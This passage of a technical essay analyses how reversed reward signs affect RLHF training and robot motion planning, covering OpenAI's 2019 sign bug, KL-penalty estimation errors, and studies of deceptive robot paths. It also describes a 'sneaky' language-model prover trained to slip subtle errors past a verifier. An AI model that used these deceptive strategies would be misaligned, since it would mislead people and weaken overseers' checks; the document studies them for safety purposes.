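Here r(y) is the reward model's score, ρ(y) is the probability of y under the starting model, and π(y) is its probability under the model in training. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a continuation ten times as likely, the penalty is 2.30β. The log ratio averaged over the output of the model in training is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise.

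For the happy-text task, the researchers adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near 10. A typical continuation was then about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely as at the start of training, a factor of only about 1.5 per token. The raters judged mood, so the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

We can work out which probabilities give the highest average total reward. The average is

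Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · ln( π(y) ÷ ρ(y) ) ]

Moving the score inside the logarithm turns this into

−β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) ÷ ( ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) )

The products ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) don't generally add up to 1. Dividing each by their sum, Z, gives a proper set of probabilities, π\*, and the average becomes

β · ln Z − β · KL(π, π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π\*. The best model is therefore

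π\*(y) = ρ(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) ÷ Z

This has the same form as the observer's posterior in the first section, with the starting probability in place of the prior.

### Four combinations of signs

Suppose the starting model writes a kind continuation with probability 0.60, a rude one with probability 0.399 and gibberish with probability 0.001. The reward model scores them +1, −1 and 0, and β is 0.5. With the correct signs, multiplying each probability by e^(reward/β) gives 0.60 × e² = 4.43 for kind text, 0.399 × e⁻² = 0.054 for rude text and 0.001 for gibberish. Dividing each product by their sum gives kind text a probability of 0.99.

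Reversing only the reward changes the sign of the exponents. The products become 0.081, 2.95 and 0.001, and rude text has a probability of 0.97.

If the penalty is reversed, the formula for π\* no longer applies, because the program now rewards the model for moving away from its starting point. The average reward is then highest when the model always writes the same thing, which gives a total of r − β · ln ρ. This total is 1.26 for kind text, −0.54 for rude text and 3.45 for gibberish, which has the highest total because it was so unlikely at the start. Reversing the reward as well changes the totals for kind and rude text to −0.74 and 1.46, but gibberish stays at 3.45.

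| Reward | Penalty | Kind | Rude | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 0.99 | 0.01 | under 0.001 |
| Reversed | Correct | 0.03 | 0.97 | under 0.001 |
| Correct | Reversed | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reversed | Reversed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These are the best possible results under each formula, but a real run might not reach them. Training changes the model gradually, and a reversed penalty rewards whatever has already become more likely, so the model could instead get stuck repeating one ordinary sentence. OpenAI's program automatically raised β by up to 2% per update whenever the divergence was too high. With a reversed penalty, this would have increased the bonus for moving further from the starting model. At 2% per update, β doubles every 35 updates, and a standard run on this task had nearly 2,000 updates.

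The penalty keeps the text fluent, so the model writes fluent text that people dislike only if the reward is reversed and the penalty is not. Without a penalty, the reversed run would probably have drifted towards strange strings with extremely low scores, just as GPT-2 drifted towards strange strings with high scores, about 8, in the product-review test. With the penalty's weight β at 0.5, a score of −8 in a reversed run would multiply a string's starting probability by e¹⁶, or about 9 million. But a particular string of nonsense may start with a probability far below one in 9 million, in which case it stays rare.

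### Which signs the bug reversed

Ziegler and colleagues write that the bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Taken literally, their description matches the last row of the table, but the model wrote natural language.

The likely explanation is that by "the reward" they mean the total, R, which already includes the penalty. They say that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text. This is true of R, but flipping the score r alone produces fluent rude text. If the bug flipped the penalty and then flipped the total, the penalty changed sign twice and ended up correct:

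r − β · KL → r + β · KL → −(r + β · KL) = −r − β · KL

Writer reconstructs the bug in the same way and suggests that someone may have deleted a single minus sign in code used for both the penalty and the total. This could happen in a hypothetical program that stores s = −1 and computes the total as −s · (r + s · β · KL), which equals r − β · KL. Deleting the minus sign in s = −1 would change the total to −r − β · KL. Writer adds that OpenAI never revealed the exact details, so this remains a guess that fits the outcome.

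OpenAI's released code doesn't show whether the reversed run collected human choices during training. The *lm-human-preferences* repository has programs for training reward models and language models, but none for collecting labels. Ziegler and colleagues say that it covers only the offline case, in which all the human choices are about text from the original model. If the reversed run did collect choices during training, it used a system that OpenAI did not publish.

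The signs in OpenAI's published code evidently work. For *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), engineers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, ran that code and wrote their own version, with nearly identical learning curves. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and PPO is the learning algorithm that OpenAI used.) Their written explanation, however, adds β times the log ratio to the reward, where the OpenAI paper subtracts it. In their example, training has made one token more likely, with a log ratio of 0.6351, and the printed formula gives it a bonus of 0.6351β instead of a penalty. Their program behaves like OpenAI's, so the mistake is presumably only in the text.

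### Other places to lose a minus sign

The OpenAI paper itself has a misprint of this kind. It gives the reward model's loss, which training minimizes, as the average log of the probability that the model assigns to the rater's choice. The formula is missing a minus sign in front, so minimizing it as printed would train the reward model to give the lowest scores to the text that raters prefer.

A programmer who copied the printed formula would reverse the reward but leave the KL penalty unchanged, a combination that leads to fluent rude text. The programmer couldn't detect the mistake from the size of the scores, because OpenAI's program rescales them to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. OpenAI's main experiments clearly did not have this error, since raters preferred the happy-text model to the original GPT-2 88% of the time.

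Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, print a similar loss for pairs of texts in two equivalent forms:

−log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ) = log( 1 + exp( r(rejected) − r(chosen) ) )

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The form on the right has no leading minus sign and subtracts the scores in the opposite order. A programmer who combines the subtraction order of one form with the rest of the other reverses the reward model.

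Huang and colleagues also describe direct preference optimization, a widely used method that trains the language model on pairs of texts without a separate reward model. Its formula compares the model's probabilities with the starting model's, and so serves as both the reward and the KL penalty. If someone swaps the chosen and rejected texts in the data, the preference reverses, but the formula still keeps the model close to the starting model. The best result under the formula is again fluent text that people dislike.

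In reinforcement learning, the effect of losing a minus sign depends on where the KL penalty is. RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* gives the simplest loss as minus the average of each text's log probability times its reward relative to the other texts in the batch. OpenAI's 2019 code put the penalty inside the reward, so deleting this minus sign would reverse both the reward and the penalty, and training would favor gibberish. But according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the open-source training program open-instruct applies the penalty directly in the loss. Deleting the same minus sign there would reverse only the reward.

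The lecture also notes that many current recipes for training reasoning models have no KL term. These recipes typically reward answers that a program can check. If the reward were reversed, a fluent wrong answer would get the same reward as gibberish, so a model that starts out fluent can stay fluent even without a KL penalty.

### When the penalty becomes a reward

Users of open training software have reported a different error, in which the formula is correct but one of the quantities in it has the wrong sign. The KL divergence is never negative, but programs usually estimate it from samples, and the estimate can fall below zero if the samples don't follow the model's own probabilities. The *Training FAQ* in Hugging Face's documentation for its TRL training library warns that subtracting a negative penalty increases the reward. This bonus may be much easier for a model to exploit than the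 reward it is supposed to learn.

One cause is a minimum text length. Suppose the starting model gives the end-of-text marker a probability of 0.01 and all other tokens together 0.99. The model in training gives the marker 0.90 and splits 0.10 among the other tokens in the same proportions as before. Because the text is still too short to end, the program ignores the marker and picks another token. The log ratio for that token is ln(0.10 ÷ 0.99), or −2.29, although the true divergence between the two models is 3.82. Over 20 tokens with β at 0.1, the model gains a bonus of 4.6, even though its text up to that point is no different from the starting model's.

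The FAQ reverses the probabilities in this case. It describes a low probability for the end marker and high probabilities for everything else, which would make the estimate slightly positive. *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, describes the case correctly and gives another cause. A program that generates several texts at once fills up the shorter ones with padding tokens, and the model can learn to give these tokens very low probabilities unless the program leaves them out of the calculation.

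In *Unstable PPO training*, another post on the forum, a user describes their own training run. They rewarded a language model with scores from a model that judged whether a paragraph answered a question, and got a highly negative KL estimate.

Huang and colleagues also turn off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it gives the same text a different probability each time and makes the KL penalty unreliable. In the 2023 post, Hugging Face suggests that the implementation of Adam, a standard optimizer, may also lead to negative estimates. A different implementation from OpenAI's made the early updates so large that one estimate of the divergence was about six times as high. The penalty may then have become so large that training mainly taught the model to reduce it.

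### What the case reports can show

All of these cases are accidents or misprints. Researchers also reverse rewards on purpose. Their experiments show what a reversal does, but not how often one happens by mistake.

In the 2019 case, an ordinary code change reversed the reward, and an experienced team didn't notice until the run was over. We can't estimate from this case how likely such an error is, because nobody has counted the training runs that had no such bug or the unreported runs that did.

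The reports we have are also not a random sample, because a programmer whose model produces gibberish will usually fix the code and has no reason to publish anything. Ziegler and colleagues call their bug remarkable because it did not produce gibberish. They say that flipping the reward would "usually" produce gibberish, and they may be speaking from experience, but they give no other examples.

Errors with small effects may go unreported because nobody finds them. In 2023, Hugging Face's engineers noted that OpenAI's 2019 code shuffled the data with the same random seed in every process, which they believed was a bug. It had apparently done no obvious harm. Training results also vary so much that a bad run may not make anyone suspect a bug. One of OpenAI's models for vivid descriptions performed poorly, and Ziegler and colleagues attributed this to randomness. They may well have been right,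 but a modest coding error could produce a similar result.

Negative KL estimates are easier to notice than reversed rewards, which may partly explain why there are more complaints about them. Hugging Face recommends watching the KL divergence during training, and a user who sees a value below zero knows that something is wrong because the true value can't be negative. A reversed reward can occur without producing an impossible value.

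### If the reward had been an observer's belief

The raters in 2019 could see that the text was bad, even if they couldn't stop the run. But when a robot misleads an observer about its goal, the observer doesn't know that anything is wrong.

In the five-move example, a robot with a reversed Brier score makes the observer more confident in a false goal than a correct robot makes them in the true one. Observers asked how clear the robot's intentions were would probably rate the reversed robot slightly higher. A reversed log score would be easier to catch, because observers would be undecided between two false goals and might complain that the robot's movements were confusing.

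Observers may later find out that their beliefs were wrong. Someone who expects the robot to take the left-hand bottle and sees it take the right-hand one may report a fault after a few such surprises. But this depends on the truth becoming visible soon enough, and a reader who wrongly believes a summary is accurate may never check it against the original.

OpenAI's work on summaries shows that high ratings can hide a problem with a model, even without a sign error. Raters preferred the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers disagreed with the raters, because they found that the model mostly copied whole sentences. They suspected that raters chose the copies because copying is quick to check. The copied sentences were usually accurate, so the raters were not badly misinformed.

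A reversed belief objective can also include a term that works like the KL penalty, such as the penalty on plan cost in Persiani and Hellström's planner. If only the legibility term changed sign, this penalty would still discourage strange detours, so observers would have less reason to suspect a fault.

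## Experiments in which one motion planner informs or misleads people

Between 2013 and 2015, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used nearly the same motion planner both to inform people and to mislead them. Dragan and Srinivasa first used it to help people guess which object a robot was reaching for. With Holladay, they then changed the objective so that people would guess wrong. Both versions used the same observer model and improved a path step by step, so these experiments come close to showing how a sign error would affect human observers.

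### How much legible motion helped

For an experiment first published in 2013, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They showed participants slowed-down videos of a reach for one of two objects that stood close together. Some participants saw a moving dot, some saw the two-armed robot HERB and others saw a person. The reach either took the ordinary direct path or bulged away from the other object. The researchers cropped out the person's head so that participants could not follow the person's gaze, and they gave HERB the same timing, elbow position and finger movements on both paths.

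Some participants rated how well the movement matched what they had expected. The others had to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal and name it. A wrong answer scored 0, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came. The average score was 6.75 for the legible paths and 5.73 for the direct ones. Someone who stopped the video at a random moment and guessed would average 2.5.

Dragan and Srinivasa don't convert this difference into seconds, but we can estimate how much time it represents. The score of 2.5 for random guessing suggests a scale from 0 to 10, because half of the guesses would be right and those would score 5 on average. On that scale, people would gain roughly 1.02 points by giving the correct answer a tenth of the video's length earlier, although some of the difference may have come from fewer wrong answers.

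The choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. For HERB, the two paths had similar ratings under the legibility formula, 0.67 and 0.63. The advantage was clear for the dot and for HERB but weaker for the person. People who watched the legible human reach were usually right but took longer to answer. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that observers have strong expectations about human movement and lose confidence when a person moves even slightly oddly.

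### Why the planner needed a limit

The legibility score favours ever larger bulges in the path because of the cost that Dragan and Srinivasa assume the observer has in mind, which is half the squared speed of the hand, added up over time. With this cost, the cheapest way from the hand's position Q to a goal g in the remaining time τ (tau) costs |Q − g|² ÷ 2τ. The observer compares the true goal G with the other goal D, so the odds in favour of G are proportional to

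exp( ( |Q − D|² − |Q − G|² ) ÷ 2τ )

When we multiply out the squares, the |Q|² terms cancel. The remaining expression grows at a constant rate as the hand moves in the direction from D to G, so each further centimetre multiplies the odds by the same factor. With path length as the cost, the odds in the earlier two-bottle example could not exceed 55 to 1, but here they have no upper limit. They can also get arbitrarily close to zero, so a planner with the wrong sign could keep raising its score by moving the hand further towards the wrong object and past it.

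Real observers stop behaving like the model long before that. Dragan and Srinivasa tested seven paths, ranging from a straight path to one with a cost cap of 320, on 297 people who each watched a 28-second video of a dot. People scored significantly higher on paths with caps of 20 and above than on the straight path. The choice of path explained about 20% of the variation in scores, ten times as much as in the earlier experiment. The average score was highest at a cap of 40 and did not fall significantly at higher caps.

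At the highest cap, however, people either answered almost at once or waited until the end, so stopping the video revealed little about the middle of the movement. The researchers therefore had participants answer at fixed times in their follow-up study. They also asked how strongly participants believed that the dot was heading for neither goal, and this belief was significantly stronger at a cap of 320 than at 40.

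### Turning the planner around

Dragan and colleagues began their work on deception by asking six people to draw deceptive paths for a dot. About two thirds of the paths exaggerated a movement towards the wrong goal before going to the right one. Another 14% switched back and forth between the goals, and about 5% stayed between them for as long as possible. A professional animator, who drew paths separately, also preferred to head for the wrong goal first, because the observer would then hold the false belief for longer and with more confidence.

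The researchers then wrote an objective for the planner. In the notation of the first section, it looks for the path ξ that minimizes

∫ P(G | ξ up to t) dt

Here G is the true goal, and the program computes the observer's posterior exactly as it does for legible motion. Dragan and colleagues also wrote an objective for each of the three strategies. To exaggerate, the planner maximizes the probability of a decoy D:

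∫ P(D | ξ up to t) dt

To switch, it maximizes

∫ P(σ(t) | ξ up to t) dt

where σ(t) (sigma) is the goal that the robot should suggest at time t. The researchers set it to the decoy in the first and third quarters of the movement and to the true goal in the second and fourth. To stay ambiguous, the planner minimizes the gap between the two probabilities:

∫ | P(G | ξ up to t) − P(D | ξ up to t) | dt

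When there are two possible goals, a planner that minimizes the probability an observer assigns to the true goal exaggerates its motion towards the decoy. Reversing the legibility objective therefore produces the strategy people most often chose when they wanted to deceive, without anyone programming that strategy explicitly.

Dragan and colleagues say that legible motion with two goals optimizes the negative of the exaggerating objective. This is strictly true only if both weight time the same way, but the legibility score gives early moments more weight, while the deceptive objectives weight all moments equally. Accidentally flipping the sign of the legibility score would keep the early weighting, so the resulting path would probably mislead people most at the start and turn to the true goal sooner than the paths in these experiments.

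### How well the deceptive paths worked

To test the paths, Dragan and colleagues showed each person one short clip of a moving dot and asked which of two goals it was heading for and how confident they were. The dot followed the planner's exaggerating path, the animator's path, a path drawn by one of the six volunteers or the straight path, and the clip stopped near the beginning, in the middle or near the end. The researchers analysed the answers of 234 people.

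Wherever the clip stopped, each deceptive path misled significantly more people than the straight path, except for the planner's path near the end. By then it had begun to turn, and 65% of the viewers recognized the true goal, though about a third were still wrong. The planner produces smooth movements, so its path has to turn earlier than the volunteer's, which hovered around the decoy before moving on.

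In the next study, 313 people saw clips of the exaggerating, switching or ambiguous path. The exaggerating path misled the most people, as the model had predicted, and the ambiguous path came second.

The ambiguous path ran up the middle, so the observer model gives each goal a probability of about 50%. Many viewers were unsure, but surprisingly many were very confident that the dot was heading for one goal or the other, an effect the model leaves out. Viewers' average belief can therefore be near 50% even when some of them hold firm and opposite beliefs. Some of the confident viewers came to believe something false, though the movement gave them no evidence for it.

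Dragan and colleagues repeated the test with a real robot arm and 120 people, again online. The program planned both the deceptive and the ordinary path in under a second, and the two plans differed only in their objective. The deceptive path misled far more people than the ordinary one, and the point at which the clip stopped made no significant difference.

The viewers' comments fit the observer model quite well. People the arm had misled said that its first movement to the left would have been inefficient if it had been reaching for the bottle on the right. When the arm finally turned to the right, some of them dismissed the turn as an adjustment of its angle.

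Savas and colleagues later compared this planner with their own on a grid with obstacles and two possible goals. Dragan and colleagues' step-by-step method can get stuck on a path that is only better than similar ones, whereas Savas and colleagues' linear programming finds the best route overall. Savas and colleagues showed each of 320 people part of one route. Their route caused about twice as many wrong guesses about the goal as the older method's and ten times as many as the shortest route. People who saw more than the first quarter of the older method's route recognized the true goal with high confidence.

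The comparison somewhat favours the newer planner, because Dragan and colleagues designed their planner for smooth motion without a grid. But the comparison still suggests that the harm from a reversed objective depends on the optimizer as well as the formula. If engineers replaced a weak optimizer with a strong one and didn't notice a sign error, the robot would mislead more people than before.

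### How people explained a misleading robot

An accidental reversal will last longer if the people it misleads don't recognize it as a fault. Dragan and colleagues studied people's explanations in a game with 12 players. Each player had to guess which of two bottles a robot arm was about to take and grab it first. In two practice rounds, the arm moved directly to each bottle in turn, and in the next round it took a deceptive path.

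Afterwards, the players rated the robot as less trustworthy and as a better adversary than before. They also found it more engaging, but this change was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. No group had an honest final round, so we can't tell how much the ratings would have changed without the deception.

Seven players thought the robot had deceived them on purpose, and five did not. Two of the five believed a programmer had scripted the movement by hand. The other three thought the arm had to move that way, for example because it needed to stretch. People who explain a robot's movement like this have no reason to report it, even if a sign error caused it.

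Trust seemed to fall less among the players who thought the deception was unintended, but that group had only five people, so the evidence is weak. If the pattern is real, people who excuse a faulty robot's movements are also the most likely to keep relying on them.

The correct objective, by contrast, seems to increase trust. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015), people worked with a robot on a physical task. The results suggest that predictable and legible motion improved their performance and made them more trusting and comfortable.

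Dragan and colleagues' percentages don't tell us how often an accidental reversal would mislead someone who works beside a robot. They always reversed the objective on purpose and kept the task to a single short movement. Their participants also differed from co-workers. The players in the game knew that the robot was their opponent, and the online viewers lost nothing by guessing wrong. A co-worker may have seen the robot's motion indicate its goal correctly for months and has no reason to expect a trick, so a sudden reversal could mislead them more easily. But a co-worker who is unsure can wait, while most of the online viewers had to choose one of two goals.

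The studies do mention that a robot that can plan deceptive motion can also calculate how deceptive its ordinary motion is, and could use the result to avoid misleading people by accident. None of the seven studies tested this. To catch a sign error, the check would also have to use code that doesn't contain the error.

### What people learn from repeated deception

A robot with a sign error would mislead the same people repeatedly, and they might learn to allow for it. Dragan and colleagues tested this with 51 people, who each watched six movements of a dot. The researchers paused each movement halfway, asked for a guess at the goal, and then played the rest, which revealed the true goal.

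One group always saw exaggerating paths, which pointed to the decoy. These paths fooled everyone in the first round, but their effect had dropped sharply by the sixth and last round. Another group always saw ambiguous paths, which fooled about 40% of people in the first round. In the last round, the ambiguous path misled significantly more people than the exaggerating one. The two groups did not differ significantly over all six rounds, but each had only about 17 people.

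Dragan and colleagues looked for a better strategy for the robot by treating each round as a zero-sum game, in which one side wins what the other loses. The robot's movement conveys either the true goal or the decoy, and the person either trusts the movement or assumes the opposite. The table shows what the person wins in each case.

| | Robot is truthful | Robot lies |
|---|---|---|
| Person trusts | 1 | −1 |
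| Person distrusts | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the robot lies with probability q. A person who trusts it wins (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q on average, and a person who distrusts it wins 2q − 1. If either strategy has a positive average, the person can choose it. The robot therefore does best by lying at random half the time (q = ½), which makes both averages zero and leaves the person right only half the time, whatever they do.

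A third group saw this strategy, except that the robot always lied in the first round, when people did not yet expect it. It lied again in rounds two, four and six and was truthful in rounds three and five. Over the six rounds, this mixture misled significantly more people than either of the other strategies. When the robot pointed to the decoy in round six, people in this group still tended to believe it, while people who had seen only decoys mostly did not. Since both groups saw an exaggerating path in that round, the difference probably came from their earlier experience.

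A robot with a sign error misleads people every time, so q = 1. Its motion is still informative when there are only two goals. The robot never goes to the goal it seems to be heading for, so it must be going to the other one, and a person who distrusts it always wins.

If an engineer corrects the sign after people have learned to distrust the robot, the robot becomes truthful, but people still assume the opposite. It therefore misleads them until they learn to trust it again (the lower left cell of the table).

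A bug that reverses the sign only in some situations, such as when the robot uses its left arm, would be harder for people to learn. Someone who hadn't noticed the connection with the left arm would see motions that were sometimes informative and sometimes misleading, much like the mixed strategy.

### Why more goals make a liar harder to read

With more than two goals, knowing that the robot is lying rules out the goal it seems to be moving toward but doesn't identify the true one. Suppose all n goals are equally likely, the robot picks one of the false goals at random, and its movement makes this choice obvious. An observer who knows that the robot always lies is then left with n − 1 possible goals.

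| Number of goals | Chance of guessing right without watching | Chance of guessing right after watching a known liar | Information gained (bits) | Information needed to identify the goal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 3.32 |

With ten goals, an experienced observer does barely better than someone who never looks at the robot.

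A planner with a sign error chooses its decoys in a pattern, so an observer who knows the pattern can partly infer the goal. With three bottles in a row, the arm hides its goal by moving right when the goal is the left bottle, left when it is the right bottle, and to either side when it is the middle bottle. An observer who knows this and sees the arm move right can infer that the goal is the left or middle bottle. If the arm chooses sides at random when the goal is the middle bottle, the left bottle is twice as likely as the middle one, so guessing left is correct two thirds of the time. This is better than the 0.50 in the table but worse than with two bottles, where the observer can be certain.

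The middle bottle is also the goal that a correct planner can do least to make clear. Dragan and Srinivasa found that the most legible path to a goal between two others is the ordinary straight one, because any bulge would suggest one of the neighbours. The sign error therefore changes the path to the middle bottle a lot, even though the correct objective doesn't change it.

In a second experiment, Savas and colleagues measured how much people still know about a robot's goal after it has misled them. They showed 240 people part of a route on a map with four possible goals and asked for the most likely goal and the second most likely one. Their planner and Dragan and colleagues' method did not differ significantly in how often people's first guesses were wrong. When the researchers counted a person as wrong only if both guesses were wrong, Dragan and colleagues' method became much less deceptive,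 while the result for their own planner hardly changed.

Many of the people misled by the older method therefore had the true goal as their second guess. If they had learned that the robot was lying, they could have switched to that guess and been right. Most of the people misled by the newer planner had left the true goal out of their top two guesses, so distrust would usually have led them to another false goal.

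### Informing one observer while misleading another

The 2026 planner by Yammanuru and colleagues contains both the correct and the reversed objective, because each observer's weight, M, can be positive or negative. The program calculates a legibility score, L, for each observer from the part of the path that observer sees. Illegibility is 1 − L.

Yammanuru and colleagues define the best path as the one that maximizes the sum of M · L over the friendly observers plus the sum of |M| · (1 − L) over the hostile ones. When M is negative, |M| · (1 − L) equals |M| + M · L, so the whole objective is the sum of M · L over all observers, plus a constant. Changing the sign of one observer's weight reverses the objective for that observer only.

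The program departs from this definition for hostile observers. It rewards the robot for raising the probability the observer assigns to a chosen decoy, and multiplies that reward by a setting of either 1 or −1. At 1, the robot tries to convince the observer of the decoy. At −1, the program penalizes the robot for being in the observer's field of view, so the robot avoids it.

The table gives the legibility scores for two scenes that have both a friendly and a hostile observer.

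| Scene | Path | Friendly observer | Hostile observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two observers whose views partly overlap | Straight | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| | Decoy | 0.539 | 0.294 |
| | Out of the hostile observer's sight | 0.540 | 0 |
| Friendly observer (weight 1) whose whole view a hostile one (weight −0.25) shares | Straight | 0.431 | 0.442 |
| | Decoy | 0.390 | 0.400 |

The robot can inform one observer and mislead the other on the same trip when their views only partly overlap. But if the hostile observer sees everything the friendly one sees, misleading the hostile observer also misleads the friendly one. The friendly observer's score then falls from 0.431 to 0.390, even though the hostile observer has only a quarter of the weight.

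In a scene with one friendly observer, the straight path scored 0.440, and the planner raised this by only 0.012, to 0.452. In the earlier example with one hostile observer, the decoy path lowered the same starting score by 0.174, more than fourteen times the friendly observer's gain. In scenes like these, a sign error could lower an observer's score by far more than the correct objective had raised it.

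These observers are simulated. Yammanuru and colleagues calculated every score with the same observer model that the planner uses, so the scores measure how well the optimizer works. People might respond differently. The simulated observers also never learn. Yammanuru and colleagues point out that a real observer may learn to recognize a deceptive motion that the robot repeats, and suggest that the robot could then change its decoy or switch to ambiguous behaviour.

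If the minus sign in front of the whole cost were missing, their planner would also keep the robot out of a friendly observer's sight where it could, which Dragan and colleagues' planner could not do. Their planner counts the probability of the true goal as zero when the observer sees nothing, so any moment in view would add to the cost. The robot would try to move in a misleading way only where it had to pass through the observer's view.

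## Experiments that reverse the objective of a trained agent

A motion planner has its objective as a formula and can search directly for the highest-scoring path. A trained agent tries out behaviour and gradually repeats whatever earned a reward. A reversed objective can therefore change the agent only if it tries misleading behaviour during training and the reward for that behaviour is clearly higher than for other behaviour. So a sign error might affect a trained agent less reliably than a planner.

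### One coefficient for partners and rivals

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained agents to reveal or hide their goals by changing the sign of one number. A program called Alice knows which of two goals earns a reward, and a second program, Bob, has to work this out by watching Alice. Alice trains alone, without any model of Bob, to maximize

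average reward + β · I

Here I is the mutual information between Alice's goal and Alice's moves, given Alice's position. In a second version, I measures how much Alice's positions reveal about the goal. Strouse and colleagues make β positive if Bob is a partner and negative if Bob is a rival.

At each step, the program adds β times a KL divergence to the reward. The divergence measures how far the probabilities of Alice's moves under the current goal are from their average over both goals. If Alice always goes left for one goal and right for the other, the average gives each move a probability of 1/2, and the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. If Alice always goes up for both goals, the divergence is zero.

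The first task was a five-by-five grid with the two goals in the top corners. With β at 0.025, Alice moved sideways towards its goal from the first step. With β at −0.025, it went straight up and turned only when it had to. Both routes are equally short, so Alice took no extra steps to hide its goal.

The researchers then trained ten Bobs to follow each finished Alice and kept the best of the ten. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice hid it than when she revealed it. With β at zero, his time was between the two but closer to his time when Alice revealed the goal, so the negative sign slowed Bob more than the positive sign sped him up.

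With the negative sign, Alice learned to hide its goal but not to lie about it, since consistent lies carry as much mutual information about the goal as the truth. Even with the positive sign, Alice's moves may be unclear to an observer who hasn't trained with Alice. Strouse and colleagues note that a cooperative Alice may also signal by going up, if it does so for only one goal. Bob can learn this signal, but an observer who expects efficient movement learns nothing from it.

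In the second task, Alice had to take a longer route to hide which door was the right one. It needed a key to open a door, and could take either a key for the right door or a master key on the longer route. Bob had a shorter way to the doors and would get there first if Alice revealed the right one early. With β at zero or 0.25, Alice took the short route, and Bob won or tied in about 100% of rounds. With β at −0.25, Alice learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs, and Bob then won or tied much less than half the time.

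The positive sign therefore barely helped Bob in this game, because Alice was already easy to read without the extra term. The negative sign did serious damage, but only in some runs, so two engineers who made the same sign error could end up with agents that behave quite differently.

### Convincing solutions, right and wrong

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model from the GPT-4 family, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems. A smaller model, the verifier, was the observer and scored how likely each solution was to be correct. The prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role.

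The reward that worked best was

R = c · h · V′ if V′ is above zero, and −1 otherwise

Here c is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and h is +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. V′ is the verifier's score minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem. The table gives the reward for three solutions. Its last column shows a case that Kirchner and colleagues did not test, in which a bug reverses the sign of the helpful prover's entire reward.

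| Solution | Helpful role | Sneaky role | Helpful role, whole reward reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, V′ = 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, V′ = 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct or wrong, V′ below zero | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Reversing h alone produces a prover that deceives. If a bug reversed the whole reward instead, the prover could earn 1 for any solution that the verifier scored as less convincing than average, and a wrong solution would need a V′ above 1 to earn more. The prover would probably learn to write unconvincing text, since that would be easiest, and such text would put readers on their guard.

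The researchers alternated between training a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds and training the prover against it. In the main runs, the sneaky prover eventually learned to deceive the verifier, writing wrong solutions that scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. This took more training steps in later rounds, as the verifiers improved.

The size of the verifier also affected how long it stayed vulnerable. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers to attack each verifier. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable until the fifth round. One with a hundredth was vulnerable only in the first round, and attacks of up to 8,000 steps exposed no weakness in later rounds.

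However, the two roles differed in their instructions as well as their reward. The sneaky prover was told to include a subtle flaw and not to point it out. We can't tell how much of the deception came from these instructions. They were not enough on their own, because the sneaky prover's accuracy fell below 10% only after some training.

The flaws became harder to spot over time. In one problem from a late round, two flatmates split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet, where a gallon costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution's only error is giving 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounds up to four gallons instead of three, and each flatmate pays $100 instead of $75.

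The sneaky prover's solutions also became harder to identify by style. By the end of the first round, a very small classifier could tell the two provers' solutions apart almost perfectly, but in the last round it did little better than chance. An engineer could therefore have detected the reversed agent by its writing style only early in training.

The evidence about human readers is weaker. Ten people judged sneaky solutions with a one-minute limit. They were right fairly often, but less often in later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. Kirchner and colleagues call this study potentially flawed. Their larger study, with 75 people and almost 16,000 judgments, did not include the sneaky prover.

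### Helping a student at the wrong moments

In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) reversed the order in which a teacher model offered help to a student model. The teacher was Flan-T5-XL, and the student was the smaller Flan-T5-Large. The student answered yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning, and the teacher could explain only a limited share of them. Both models received instructions and examples instead of training, so the experiment shows what a reversed objective does when the agent follows it exactly.

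To choose the questions, the teacher estimated the benefit of each explanation:

benefit = P(correct answer with the teacher's explanation) − P(correct answer with the student's own reasoning)

The teacher predicts both of the student's probabilities from a few examples of the student's work, so this is a belief objective with an observer model. Normally the teacher explains the questions with the highest estimated benefit first. Saha and colleagues also had it start with the lowest, which requires changing one option in a sorting command. The table gives the student's accuracy in percent.

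| Share of questions explained | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest benefit first | 58.5 | 67.8 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 69.9 | 63.0 |
| Random order | 58.5 | 60.4 | 61.1 | 61.0 | 64.3 | 63.0 |
| Lowest benefit first | 58.5 | 53.0 | 51.1 | 50.8 | 53.4 | 62.5 |

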